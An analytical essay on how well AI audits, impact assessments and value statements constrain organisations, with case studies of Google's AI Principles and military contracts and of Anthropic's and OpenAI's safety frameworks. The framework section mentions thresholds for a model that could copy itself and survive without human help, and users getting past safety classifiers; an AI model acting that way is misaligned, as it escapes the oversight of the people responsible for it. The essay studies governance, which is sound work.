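# The effectiveness of audits, impact assessments and value statements in governing AI

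## What the three instruments are and how their effect can be judged

Audits, impact assessments and value statements are three instruments for governing artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and public bodies use AI systems to rank job applicants, price credit, select welfare claims for investigation and decide what people see online, but the people affected can rarely see how these systems work. The three instruments partly address this problem. An auditor examines a system and reports on it, an impact assessment sets out whom a system may harm, and a value statement publicly commits an organisation to certain conduct. Some laws require such instruments, and many companies adopt them voluntarily. They change a system only if someone with decision-making authority, meaning the power to approve, alter, delay or stop it, acts on them. Evidence is needed to establish how often that happens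 and under what conditions.

In an algorithmic audit, someone examines an AI system, or the organisation running it, against stated criteria and reports the findings. For example, a tester might feed a recruitment tool a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and report how often the tool ranks the man higher. Researchers disagree about what counts as an audit. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, include any independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, provided that accountability is the aim, so a newspaper investigation can qualify. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which the auditor must have formal access to the system and reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. The wider definition is more useful for judging effects because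 some influential examinations were done by people to whom the company gave no access.

An impact assessment is a structured account, normally written before deployment, of whom a system may harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. For instance, before a city buys software to rank families waiting for social housing, its officials might write down which families could unfairly lose their place and how they could appeal. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed a version for public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, with a review before purchase, public disclosure, a comment period, a period for legal challenge and regular renewal. They modelled it on the environmental impact assessment and meant it to settle whether an agency should use a system at all. Most proposals, however, leave the assessment to the organisation itself.

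A value statement, or declaration of principles, is a published statement of what an organisation will or will not do with AI. An example is a software company's public promise never to sell face recognition to the police. Codes of ethics and voluntary commitments also count as value statements, as do lists of principles that public bodies write for others to follow. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes one such list, issued by a European Commission expert group in 2019, whose seven requirements include human oversight, privacy and accountability. Critics object that such principles are hard to put into practice.

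### Who audits, and what they look at

In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party audit, a contractor it hires does so, and in a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a study that identified 189 organisations involved in auditing, gives examples of each. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Two researchers examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, while working as its contractors. The news organisation ProPublica, which had no contract with the developer, analysed a score meant to predict reoffending and showed that it falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

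Each position has drawbacks. Staff auditors have close access to the system, but their employers seldom disclose what they found or whether anyone acted on it. Contractors depend on their clients. HireVue, another candidate-screening company, released the final report of its audit only under a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results. Outsiders choose their own targets, but they struggle to get data and risk retaliation from the companies they audit. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that they can also have conflicts of interest, based on experience with audits of companies' environmental and social records.

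Labels such as "third-party audit" need checking. pymetrics marketed its study under that label although it had paid for the work and several of its employees were co-authors, and members of the research community protested in an open letter. The key requirement is auditor independence, which means the auditor's freedom from the audited party in selection, payment, access and publication. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much selection and payment matter.

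Auditors can test a system's outputs or examine an organisation's procedures. The pymetrics contractors tested outputs by running the software on deliberately biased data and measuring the results. In a procedural audit, auditors check whether the organisation keeps records, assigns responsibility, tests before release and handles complaints. The consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue was closer to a procedural audit, since ORCAA read documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company.

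An output test can detect a biased model even at a well-run firm. A procedural audit can identify a firm that does not know whether its model is biased, but it can also pass a bad system if the documentation is complete. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues for auditing the whole development process as well as the finished product.

### Five levels of effect

People who call an audit or an assessment a success may mean quite different things. Five levels of effect are worth keeping apart:

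1. The document exists: the organisation has published or filed the report, assessment or statement.
2. It reveals something true and new about the system or the organisation.
3. The system changes, or the organisation withdraws it.
4. Harm falls for the people whom the system affects.
5. Decision-making authority moves, so that someone who could not block or alter the system now can.

A hypothetical bank uses a model to approve or refuse personal loans. A regulator asks for an audit, and the bank hires a firm, which delivers forty pages on the bank's policies without testing the model, so nobody learns how the model treats applicants. If the firm does test the model, it might find that the model refuses 30% of applicants from six poor districts but only 20% of applicants elsewhere with the same incomes and repayment records, and trace the gap to the model's use of postcodes. Even then, the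 head of lending can ignore the finding and leave the model unchanged.

Now suppose the bank removes the postcode from the model. Of every 1,000 applicants from the six districts, the model approves 800, up from 700. But branch staff, worried about defaults, start asking these applicants for extra documents, and 100 of the 800 give up. The bank still lends to only 700 of them, so changing the system has not reduced the harm. If the bank then drops the extra checks, the harm does fall. However, nobody has gained any power over the head of lending, who still decides alone which model the bank uses and may next year install one that singles out the same districts through applicants' employers.

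An effect at one level does not always produce a measurable effect at another. A board may give its compliance officer a veto that the officer never dares to use, which changes the officer's formal authority but leaves applicants no better off. An agency may also drop a system before launch, and the harm this avoids can't be measured because it never happened.

### Why cause is hard to establish

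Birhane and colleagues made one of the broadest attempts to find out what AI audits achieve. They gathered 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and added examples from journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups. They defined impact broadly, counting even press coverage of an overlooked harm, but still concluded that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. The impact of academic audits was often unclear, and that of consultancies' audits was mostly unclear or unstated. Some of the clearest successes came from outsiders with lawyers or a large audience. One was the withdrawal of the algorithm that graded A-level school exams in 2020, which Foxglove, a British non-profit that brings legal challenges, had worked to bring about. But students were also protesting in the streets and ministers were under heavy pressure, so we cannot know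 whether the algorithm would have been withdrawn without Foxglove.

Fair comparisons are hard to find throughout this subject. If a law requires every employer to audit, there are no unaudited employers to compare them with. If auditing is voluntary, the firms that choose it may be careful ones whose systems would have improved anyway, or ones already in trouble that want protection from criticism. The invented bank, for example, might have been about to replace its model when it ordered the audit.

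Verma and colleagues point out that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits. Luminos.Law, a firm that audits AI for corporate clients, markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential". When results are secret, outsiders may not be able to tell whether an organisation fixed a problem or ignored it, so an audit with no recorded effect may still have had one.

Random assignment would solve the comparison problem, but researchers can seldom arrange it. Instead, they usually compile a dated account of what the system did before, what the auditor or assessor reported, who made the decision, what the system did afterwards, and what other pressures were at work. This account can support a judgement about cause, with varying degrees of confidence, but it seldom provides proof.

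### The sceptical theory: ritual and symbolic compliance

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made the best-known case for the sceptical view in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and public services, and Power argued that it often reassured people more than it informed them. Auditors cannot inspect everything, so they inspect an organisation's control systems. The organisation learns to keep records that auditors can check, and the auditors do not directly examine the activity that worried the public. Verma and colleagues quote Power's description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable".

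In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman draws a similar conclusion from American employment law. Civil rights statutes banned discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do. Employers responded with written policies, grievance procedures and training. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these as good practice, and judges came to accept their presence as a sign that the employer had obeyed the law. Edelman uses the term legal endogeneity for this process, in which regulated organisations end up shaping what the law means. The result is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the visible forms of compliance while the practice the rule was meant to change continues. According to the summary of the theory in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), the process also preserves managers' prerogatives.

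*Let's Talk* (2019), an essay that applies Edelman's theory to financial regulation, identifies three conditions that favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries, the professionals who interpret the law for organisations. AI auditing has had all three. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, described a growing trade in audits with no agreed standards, methods or definition of harm, and predicted that companies would absorb process-based rules as a cost of doing business. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) qualifies the theory, cautioning that turning legal duties into management routines is not always harmful.

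Writers on AI call the resulting false assurance "audit washing", and it can occur without anyone lying. The German Marshall Fund used the term in the title of *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes audit washing as powerful interests using audits to create an impression of accountability without the substance.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines ASB 018, an American standard for validating software that analyses complex DNA samples from crime scenes. A forensic laboratory must test such software before using it in casework, partly to establish the range of samples on which it performs acceptably. The researchers read five public reports of these tests and judged that all five could pass as compliant. Yet the laboratories had mainly measured narrow software performance, avoided describing errors as failures,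 set no limits on use in response to them, and left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims. They could still comply because the standard allows a laboratory to "address" or "consider" a matter with little or no testing. The court in *US v. Anderson* nevertheless counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the software's results, much as Edelman would expect. Five reports are a small sample, and the researchers knew the laboratories' work only from these reports.

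### The favourable theory: self-regulation with a sanction behind it

DNA software also provides evidence for the other side. In *US v. Ortiz* and *US v. Johnston*, courts excluded its results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had established in their own tests of the software. These tests limited what prosecutors could show a jury because judges had the power to enforce the limit.

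*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) offers a general account of why that might work. Regulators had long argued over whether to persuade companies or punish them, and the book proposes doing both, starting with persuasion. *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker, 2021) presents the scheme as a pyramid. Advice and persuasion are at the base, followed by negotiated settlements, warning letters, civil penalties and criminal prosecution, with loss of the licence to operate at the top. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up only if the company will not cooperate, and moves back down once the company reforms.

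The threat of escalation gives a company that calculates its interests a reason to cooperate. A penalty that follows failed persuasion also looks fair, so it does less damage to the company's willingness to obey. On this reasoning, the tougher a regulator's harshest sanction is, the less often the regulator will need it, as long as companies believe the regulator can impose it.

One variant, which Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, comes close to today's AI instruments. A company writes its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the authority steps in if the company fails to enforce them. Ayres and Braithwaite insist that such delegation be "neither wholesale nor unconditional". They also recognized that a regulator on friendly terms with an industry may come to serve it, and proposed including public interest groups in the process to guard against this.

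Parker's *The Open Corporation* (2002) developed the related idea of meta-regulation, in which the state regulates how companies regulate themselves. Parker describes three phases: managers commit to self-regulation, the company acquires the skills for it, and its purpose becomes part of the company's routine. Outside pressure has to continue through every phase. In-house lawyers and compliance staff matter because they bring outside demands into the company's decisions. On this view, an audit or impact assessment is useful because it gives regulators, unions, customers and journalists a way to reach the people in charge.

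The objections are serious. Some critics cited by Parker hold that negotiated compliance plays down a real conflict between business and the public interest and invites regulatory capture. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that gradual escalation has proved difficult in practice, and suggests that officials like the pyramid partly because it endorses their professional autonomy. Another objection is that meta-regulation lets businesses avoid accountability. Parker replies in *Meta-regulation* that law that allows this does not meet the criteria for meta-regulation. The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any failure can be classed as something other than meta-regulation.

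### What each theory predicts

Both theories predict that a vague promise nobody can enforce will have little effect. Both are also consistent with success where a rule sets a measurable outcome and an authority is able and willing to stop the system, because two of the conditions for symbolic compliance are then missing. Their predictions differ for the many cases in between, where the law is enforceable but its terms are vague.

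Edelman's evidence comes from statutes that courts could enforce, so on the sceptical account a sanction is not enough. If the penalty is for a missing document, organisations will produce one, consultants will sell help with it, and officials will accept it. Effects should cluster at the first level, with an occasional discovery, and managers should keep as much control over the system as before. Responsive regulation predicts instead that effects grow with the credibility of the threat. Where companies believe that an authority will check and escalate, their self-examinations should uncover real faults and lead to repairs, often before anyone imposes a penalty.

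If a company gave up a profitable system solely because of its own unenforced principles, that would count against the sceptics, and their opponents would struggle to explain it too. If a regulator made a credible threat and only the paperwork improved, that would count against Ayres and Braithwaite. Parker counts customers, investors and the press among those who can impose sanctions, so with hindsight almost any success can be attributed to pressure from somebody. For this test, a credible sanction should therefore mean harm that an identifiable body could do to the organisation and that the organisation had reason to expect before it acted.

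## Google's AI Principles and experiments on codes of ethics

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018. Until Google revised them in February 2025, they included a promise not to build AI for weapons. The principles gave outsiders no way to enforce this promise, and Google could withdraw it at any time, so the case is close to a test of what a value statement achieves by itself. The test is imperfect because staff protests, rival companies and the American government also put pressure on Google's managers.

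### Project Maven and the list of excluded uses

Google supplied the AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone surveillance footage, partly to help the military find targets. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the next month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

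Managers resisted at first, but employees' petitions and resignations forced them not to renew the Maven contract. Pichai published the principles only days after Google confirmed that decision, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, so the published principles can't explain why Google left Maven. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work, and the military programme continued without Google.

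Google described the principles as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. They set seven objectives, including social benefit, avoiding unfair bias and accountability to people. A separate list named four kinds of AI application that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google could accept a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
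- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance technologies that breach international norms;
- technologies meant for purposes that conflict with generally recognised principles of international law and human rights.

The weapons exclusion was the firmest of the four, since it was fairly specific and allowed no weighing of benefits against risks. Even so, it is unclear whether the list would have ruled out Maven. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage does not itself injure anyone, and people could disagree about whether it "directly" facilitates injury. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The document left Pichai and other senior managers with the authority they already had, did not specify who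 would apply the list, gave staff no right of appeal and set no penalty for a breach.

The best evidence that the list constrained Google came later in 2018, when the company dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, attributes the withdrawal to the principles. Google said at the time that it could not be sure the work would fit the principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The missing certifications weaken the evidence, because Google might have lost the contract anyway and so gave up less by withdrawing.

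Later contracts suggest that the constraint was narrow. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to Israeli public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the terms barred both companies from shutting the services down or denying them to particular government entities. Google has said the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. But a supplier that can't cut off a customer has little power to enforce a list of excluded uses, and Google accepted this restriction while its own list was in force. In December 2022 Google also won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

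### The advisory council of 2019

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, made up of outside experts who would advise on difficult questions under the principles, such as face recognition. The members were unpaid and were due to meet four times a year. Munn points out in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022) that they would have had no power to veto or halt a project. People inside and outside Google objected to the choice of members, and the company dissolved the council after nine days.

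The critics had influence, as the Maven protesters had a year earlier. But the body they brought down had no authority, so the same managers continued to make every decision after it was gone.

Strategic contingency theory, which the organisation theorist David Hickson and colleagues set out in 1971, offers a way to tell a serious ethics office from a symbolic one. According to the theory, a unit has power inside an organisation if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, other units can't easily replace it, and their work depends on what it does. An ethics office might meet all three conditions if it understood both the engineering and the likely social effects of a product, nobody else in the company had that combination of skills, and product teams had to act on its findings before launch.

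A practical way to check whether an ethics office is merely symbolic is to ask what closing it would disrupt. Closing Google's council disrupted very little, because research and product teams had been free to ignore its advice. Even a council of careful, sincere people is symbolic if nobody has to respond to them.

### The 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It also dropped the list of excluded uses. Google announced the new tenets in *Responsible AI*, a blog post co-written by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. The post also introduced a new version of the company's safety framework, but did not mention that the list had been removed.

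Google now promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweighed the risks. It would also consider whether a project needed specially built technology or could use widely available general-purpose products.

In the post, Google justified the revision by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and that democracies needed to lead in a global competition. The first reason has some force, because a company that sells access to a general model can't foresee every use, whereas one that builds a targeting system knows what it is for. Even so, Google could have kept the weapons exclusion as a condition of sale. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had limits on autonomous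 weapons and mass surveillance in its Pentagon contract.

In an interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replies that a real principle commits people before a hard case comes up, so that they can't reason their way around it then. The 2018 text supports Turner, because it called for weighing benefits against risks in general but had a separate entry for weapons with no such test.

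Google did not need consent from staff, customers or any public body to make the revision. In its responsibility report the following year, Google (2026) still described its work as guided by the AI Principles, although their most specific commitment had been removed.

### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

Google's military work then grew quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched an internal AI service that ran on Gemini, Google's main AI model, and in March 2026 Google supplied Gemini agents for unclassified work by the Pentagon's three million personnel. The Pentagon was also pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, including on classified networks. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The threat of a government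 sanction therefore pushed companies to drop their limits, and Google faced no comparable threat for abandoning its own.

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, demanded that Pichai reject classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed a classified deal at 4 p.m. that day, a person familiar with it told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026).

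Google's contract with the Pentagon permits "any lawful government purpose". Both parties agree that the AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons without proper human control. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), experts said this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google also gave up the right to veto lawful operational decisions and agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Because classified networks have no connection to the public internet, Google can't see how the military uses the model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, judged the terms weaker than those OpenAI published from its own Pentagon contract.

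Google defended the deal in a statement printed in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), saying it was proud to be one of many companies supporting national security. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight such companies. If Google had refused, the Pentagon might not have lost much, although Google's own models would have stayed off the classified networks.

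Several things had changed since 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff had used to organise. The 2026 letter drew about a thousand signatures, compared with roughly 4,000 for the Maven petition. The employees had also lost the explicit weapons exclusion. Their bargaining power probably mattered more to the different outcome than the weaker text did, because staff had won in 2018 without any published principles.

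On 11 February 2026, however, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been among the successful ones. The official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. If the review caused the withdrawal, Google had an internal process that could stop a weapons project a year after the company dropped its published exclusion of weapons. By the test from strategic contingency theory, that process would count as serious, at least for technology built for a particular weapon. But the review's role in the decision is uncertain, and outsiders have no published rule for checking the next decision.

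Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to create a stronger check before Google signed the classified deal. Turner proposed a seven-person review body, appointed by the company's chief scientist, to advise on military contracts. Managers could overrule it, but AI staff would have been told in a yearly report if they had. By Turner's account, Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never gave an assessment. Turner resigned after the signing. This is one participant's account, and Turner warns that readers can't verify its descriptions of private conversations.

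Turner also hoped that a 2018 pledge would influence Google's decision. DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who became Google's chief scientist, had publicly promised not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought the pledge would oblige Dean to resign if Google accepted a contract for all lawful uses. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose any deal that crossed "basic red lines". Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which made some Pentagon officials warier of Google, according to press reports that Turner quotes. The same officials remembered that Google had abandoned Maven. The contract went ahead despite the pledge and the petition.

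Protest continued after the signing. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. The reversal may make it easier for former staff to speak about Google, but it gives them no say over the company's contracts.

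### What experiments show about individual choices

It is hard to tell from the history of Google's contracts whether the principles changed individual engineers' choices. Experiments can test the effect of a code of ethics more directly, because researchers can randomly assign who sees it. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing.

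The participants were 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each imagined having just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards, while the rest read that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 vignettes, or short descriptions of a dilemma, and chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each. In one vignette, based on a lawsuit between the self-driving car company Waymo and its rival Uber, participants decided whether to download company data to a personal drive to work at home. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company used software to cheat emissions tests.

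After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' answers to any of the 11 vignettes, among either students or professionals. On the Waymo vignette, for example, 84% of professionals in both groups chose to stay at work instead of downloading the data (41 of the 49 who saw the code and 47 of the 56 who did not). The result for students was the same when the researchers excluded the two who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the company's page.

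The study is too small to rule out a modest effect. On a vignette about collecting users' data, 15 of 29 students with the code chose the second option, compared with 12 of 34 without it. The professionals' answers differed in the same direction, with 29 of 49 choosing it compared with 26 of 56. These gaps could easily be due to chance, especially since this vignette was picked out from 11, but a larger sample might have shown whether they were. The control group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a one-line value statement. It did not test the effect of a company saying nothing about ethics.

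Evidence from other fields is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Knowing about a real scandal might work better than a code. In their own study, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would build the cheating software, and students who did not mention it were more willing to do so. But knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, so the students who mentioned it may simply have been more interested in ethics to begin with.

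In a well-known experiment published in 2008, people were paid for the puzzles they claimed to have solved, so they could earn more by lying. Those who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed fewer puzzles than those who had recalled books they read at school. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues coordinated a repeat in 25 laboratories in 2018, and their main analysis covered 4,674 participants in 19 of them. Those who had tried to recall the Commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles on average, a difference close to zero and in the opposite direction to the original finding.

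Promises may influence behaviour more than reminders do. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played a game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. Ten of the oaths improved compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath, and the other 11 had no clear effect. The wording of a commitment can therefore matter, at least when the person making it acts alone and soon afterwards.

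None of these experiments reproduces the situation inside a company. In vignette studies, people say what they would do, but the choice has no consequences for them. Cheating games involve real money, but the sums are small and the participants have no manager or colleagues. Participants also know which answer is dishonest, whereas people at Google disagreed about whether a contract broke the principles. An engineer who took the weapons exclusion seriously could refuse to work on a project or resign, but could not cancel a contract that senior managers wanted, so even an oath that made every engineer more honest might not change such contracts.

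### Whether principles are useless

Munn argues that AI principles are meaningless, because words such as "fairness" and "beneficence" can fit almost any product; isolated, because companies and university courses give little attention to ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. On the last point, Munn draws on Rességuier and Rodrigues, who argue that ethics lacks teeth because companies and governments are using it in place of regulation. Critics call the result "ethics washing", which means advertising a commitment to ethics without acting on it sufficiently. It resembles symbolic compliance, but it can happen where there is no law to comply with.

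The criticism that AI principles are meaningless applies more to Google's seven objectives than to its weapons exclusion. Almost any product can be called socially beneficial, but a promise not to build weapons rules out some products. Google's deletion of the exclusion suggests that managers saw some disadvantage in keeping it, even if only embarrassment. The criticism that the principles are toothless is harder to answer, because Google removed the promise without a penalty and signed the classified contract the following year.

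Munn also cites the ACM experiment as evidence that developers "did not alter their established ways of working". The experiment does not establish this, since the researchers asked about hypothetical situations and did not observe anyone at work. Interviews at five AI companies, which Munn also cites, give more direct evidence of how developers work. All the interviewees agreed that ethics was important, but all answered no when asked whether their development work took it into account.

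One reply to Munn is that principles help staff to coordinate. Drawing on earlier research, McNamara and colleagues note that a code can give employees a reason to decline unethical work and a way to think about problems before they arise. In a small example from the 2026 campaign, Turner posted a message asking colleagues how to make the AI Principles withstand pressure from the Pentagon, then privately invited people who had reacted with approval to sign the petition to Dean. The Maven protesters organised without such a text, though, and the 2026 campaign failed even with the principles. Principles may make a protest easier to organise, but it still needs bargaining power.

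Another reply is that a published text gives critics a standard to judge the company by. Without the 2018 list, nobody could have shown that Google's position on weapons had changed, and Hassabis would have faced less pressure to explain the change. This benefit depends on specific wording. Under the 2025 version, a critic would have to show that the benefits of a contract did not substantially outweigh its risks, which is almost impossible when the customer's use of the system is secret.

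The last reply is that principles can identify limits that legislators later make binding. Munn objects that work on principles draws limited attention and money away from more useful activity, such as auditing. Companies may also publish principles to delay legislation. Paul Nemitz, one of the critics Munn cites, accepts a role for ethics provided that legislation follows swiftly. Google's classified contract illustrates why that condition matters, because it permits use for any lawful purpose. Legal experts told Nolan that American authorities may lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance.

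## Safety frameworks written by frontier AI companies

Google's principles listed forbidden uses but gave no test for deciding whether a project fell under them. The safety frameworks of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, are more specific and link measured dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed three months later with its Preparedness Framework. Because each company writes, applies and revises its own framework, the framework may not constrain the company once a valuable model reaches a capability threshold.

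### From threshold to decision

The process starts with a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make severe harm much more likely if a model had it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

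Company staff then test the model. They might compare how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without its help. If the model crosses the threshold, the company needs certain safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards for this threshold are called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. They include programs called classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

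Finally, someone decides whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models make much of the risk unavoidable.

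OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, senior managers accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

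At both companies, the managers responsible for commercial success also make the main safety decisions. Neither framework gives anyone outside the company's governing bodies the power to stop a release.

### How Anthropic's promises changed

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It also promised to test its models every three months, and to leave a safety margin so that a model would not cross a threshold between tests. A year later it checked its compliance. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the promised margin.

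Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Under the old rules, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. The new version made this threshold a "checkpoint" that triggered more testing. Anthropic made these changes partly because it had found that the three-month deadline led teams to test often instead of testing well. The new version also tightened some rules, adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and requiring internal critics and outside experts to comment on assessments.

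In March 2025 Anthropic added more thresholds but dropped a promise to have tests ready for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that the main weapons risk came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that risk. But it loosened the standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

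The biggest change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 removed this unconditional promise. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which reproduces a TIME report.

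The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic will not commit to following the recommendations alone. It promises to delay development in only two situations:

- Anthropic has built, or will soon build, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to doing so.
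- Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures, and Anthropic has yet to match them.

Anthropic has not promised to delay if, for example, it is level with two competitors and one of them has weak safeguards, because it then has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. It can still choose to delay, as version 3.1 of its framework made explicit in April.

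In exchange, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It now publishes the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals on which it grades itself. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, version 3.4 reduced one form of internal scrutiny. Anthropic must now show completely unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance could read them. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

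### The argument over the pledge to pause

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

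Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with the AI evaluation group METR on the original idea for such policies, defended the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One original aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because a company that had promised not to train a model without them would need to have them ready in time. Karnofsky came to think specific commitments had been a mistake and ambitious public goals would work better.

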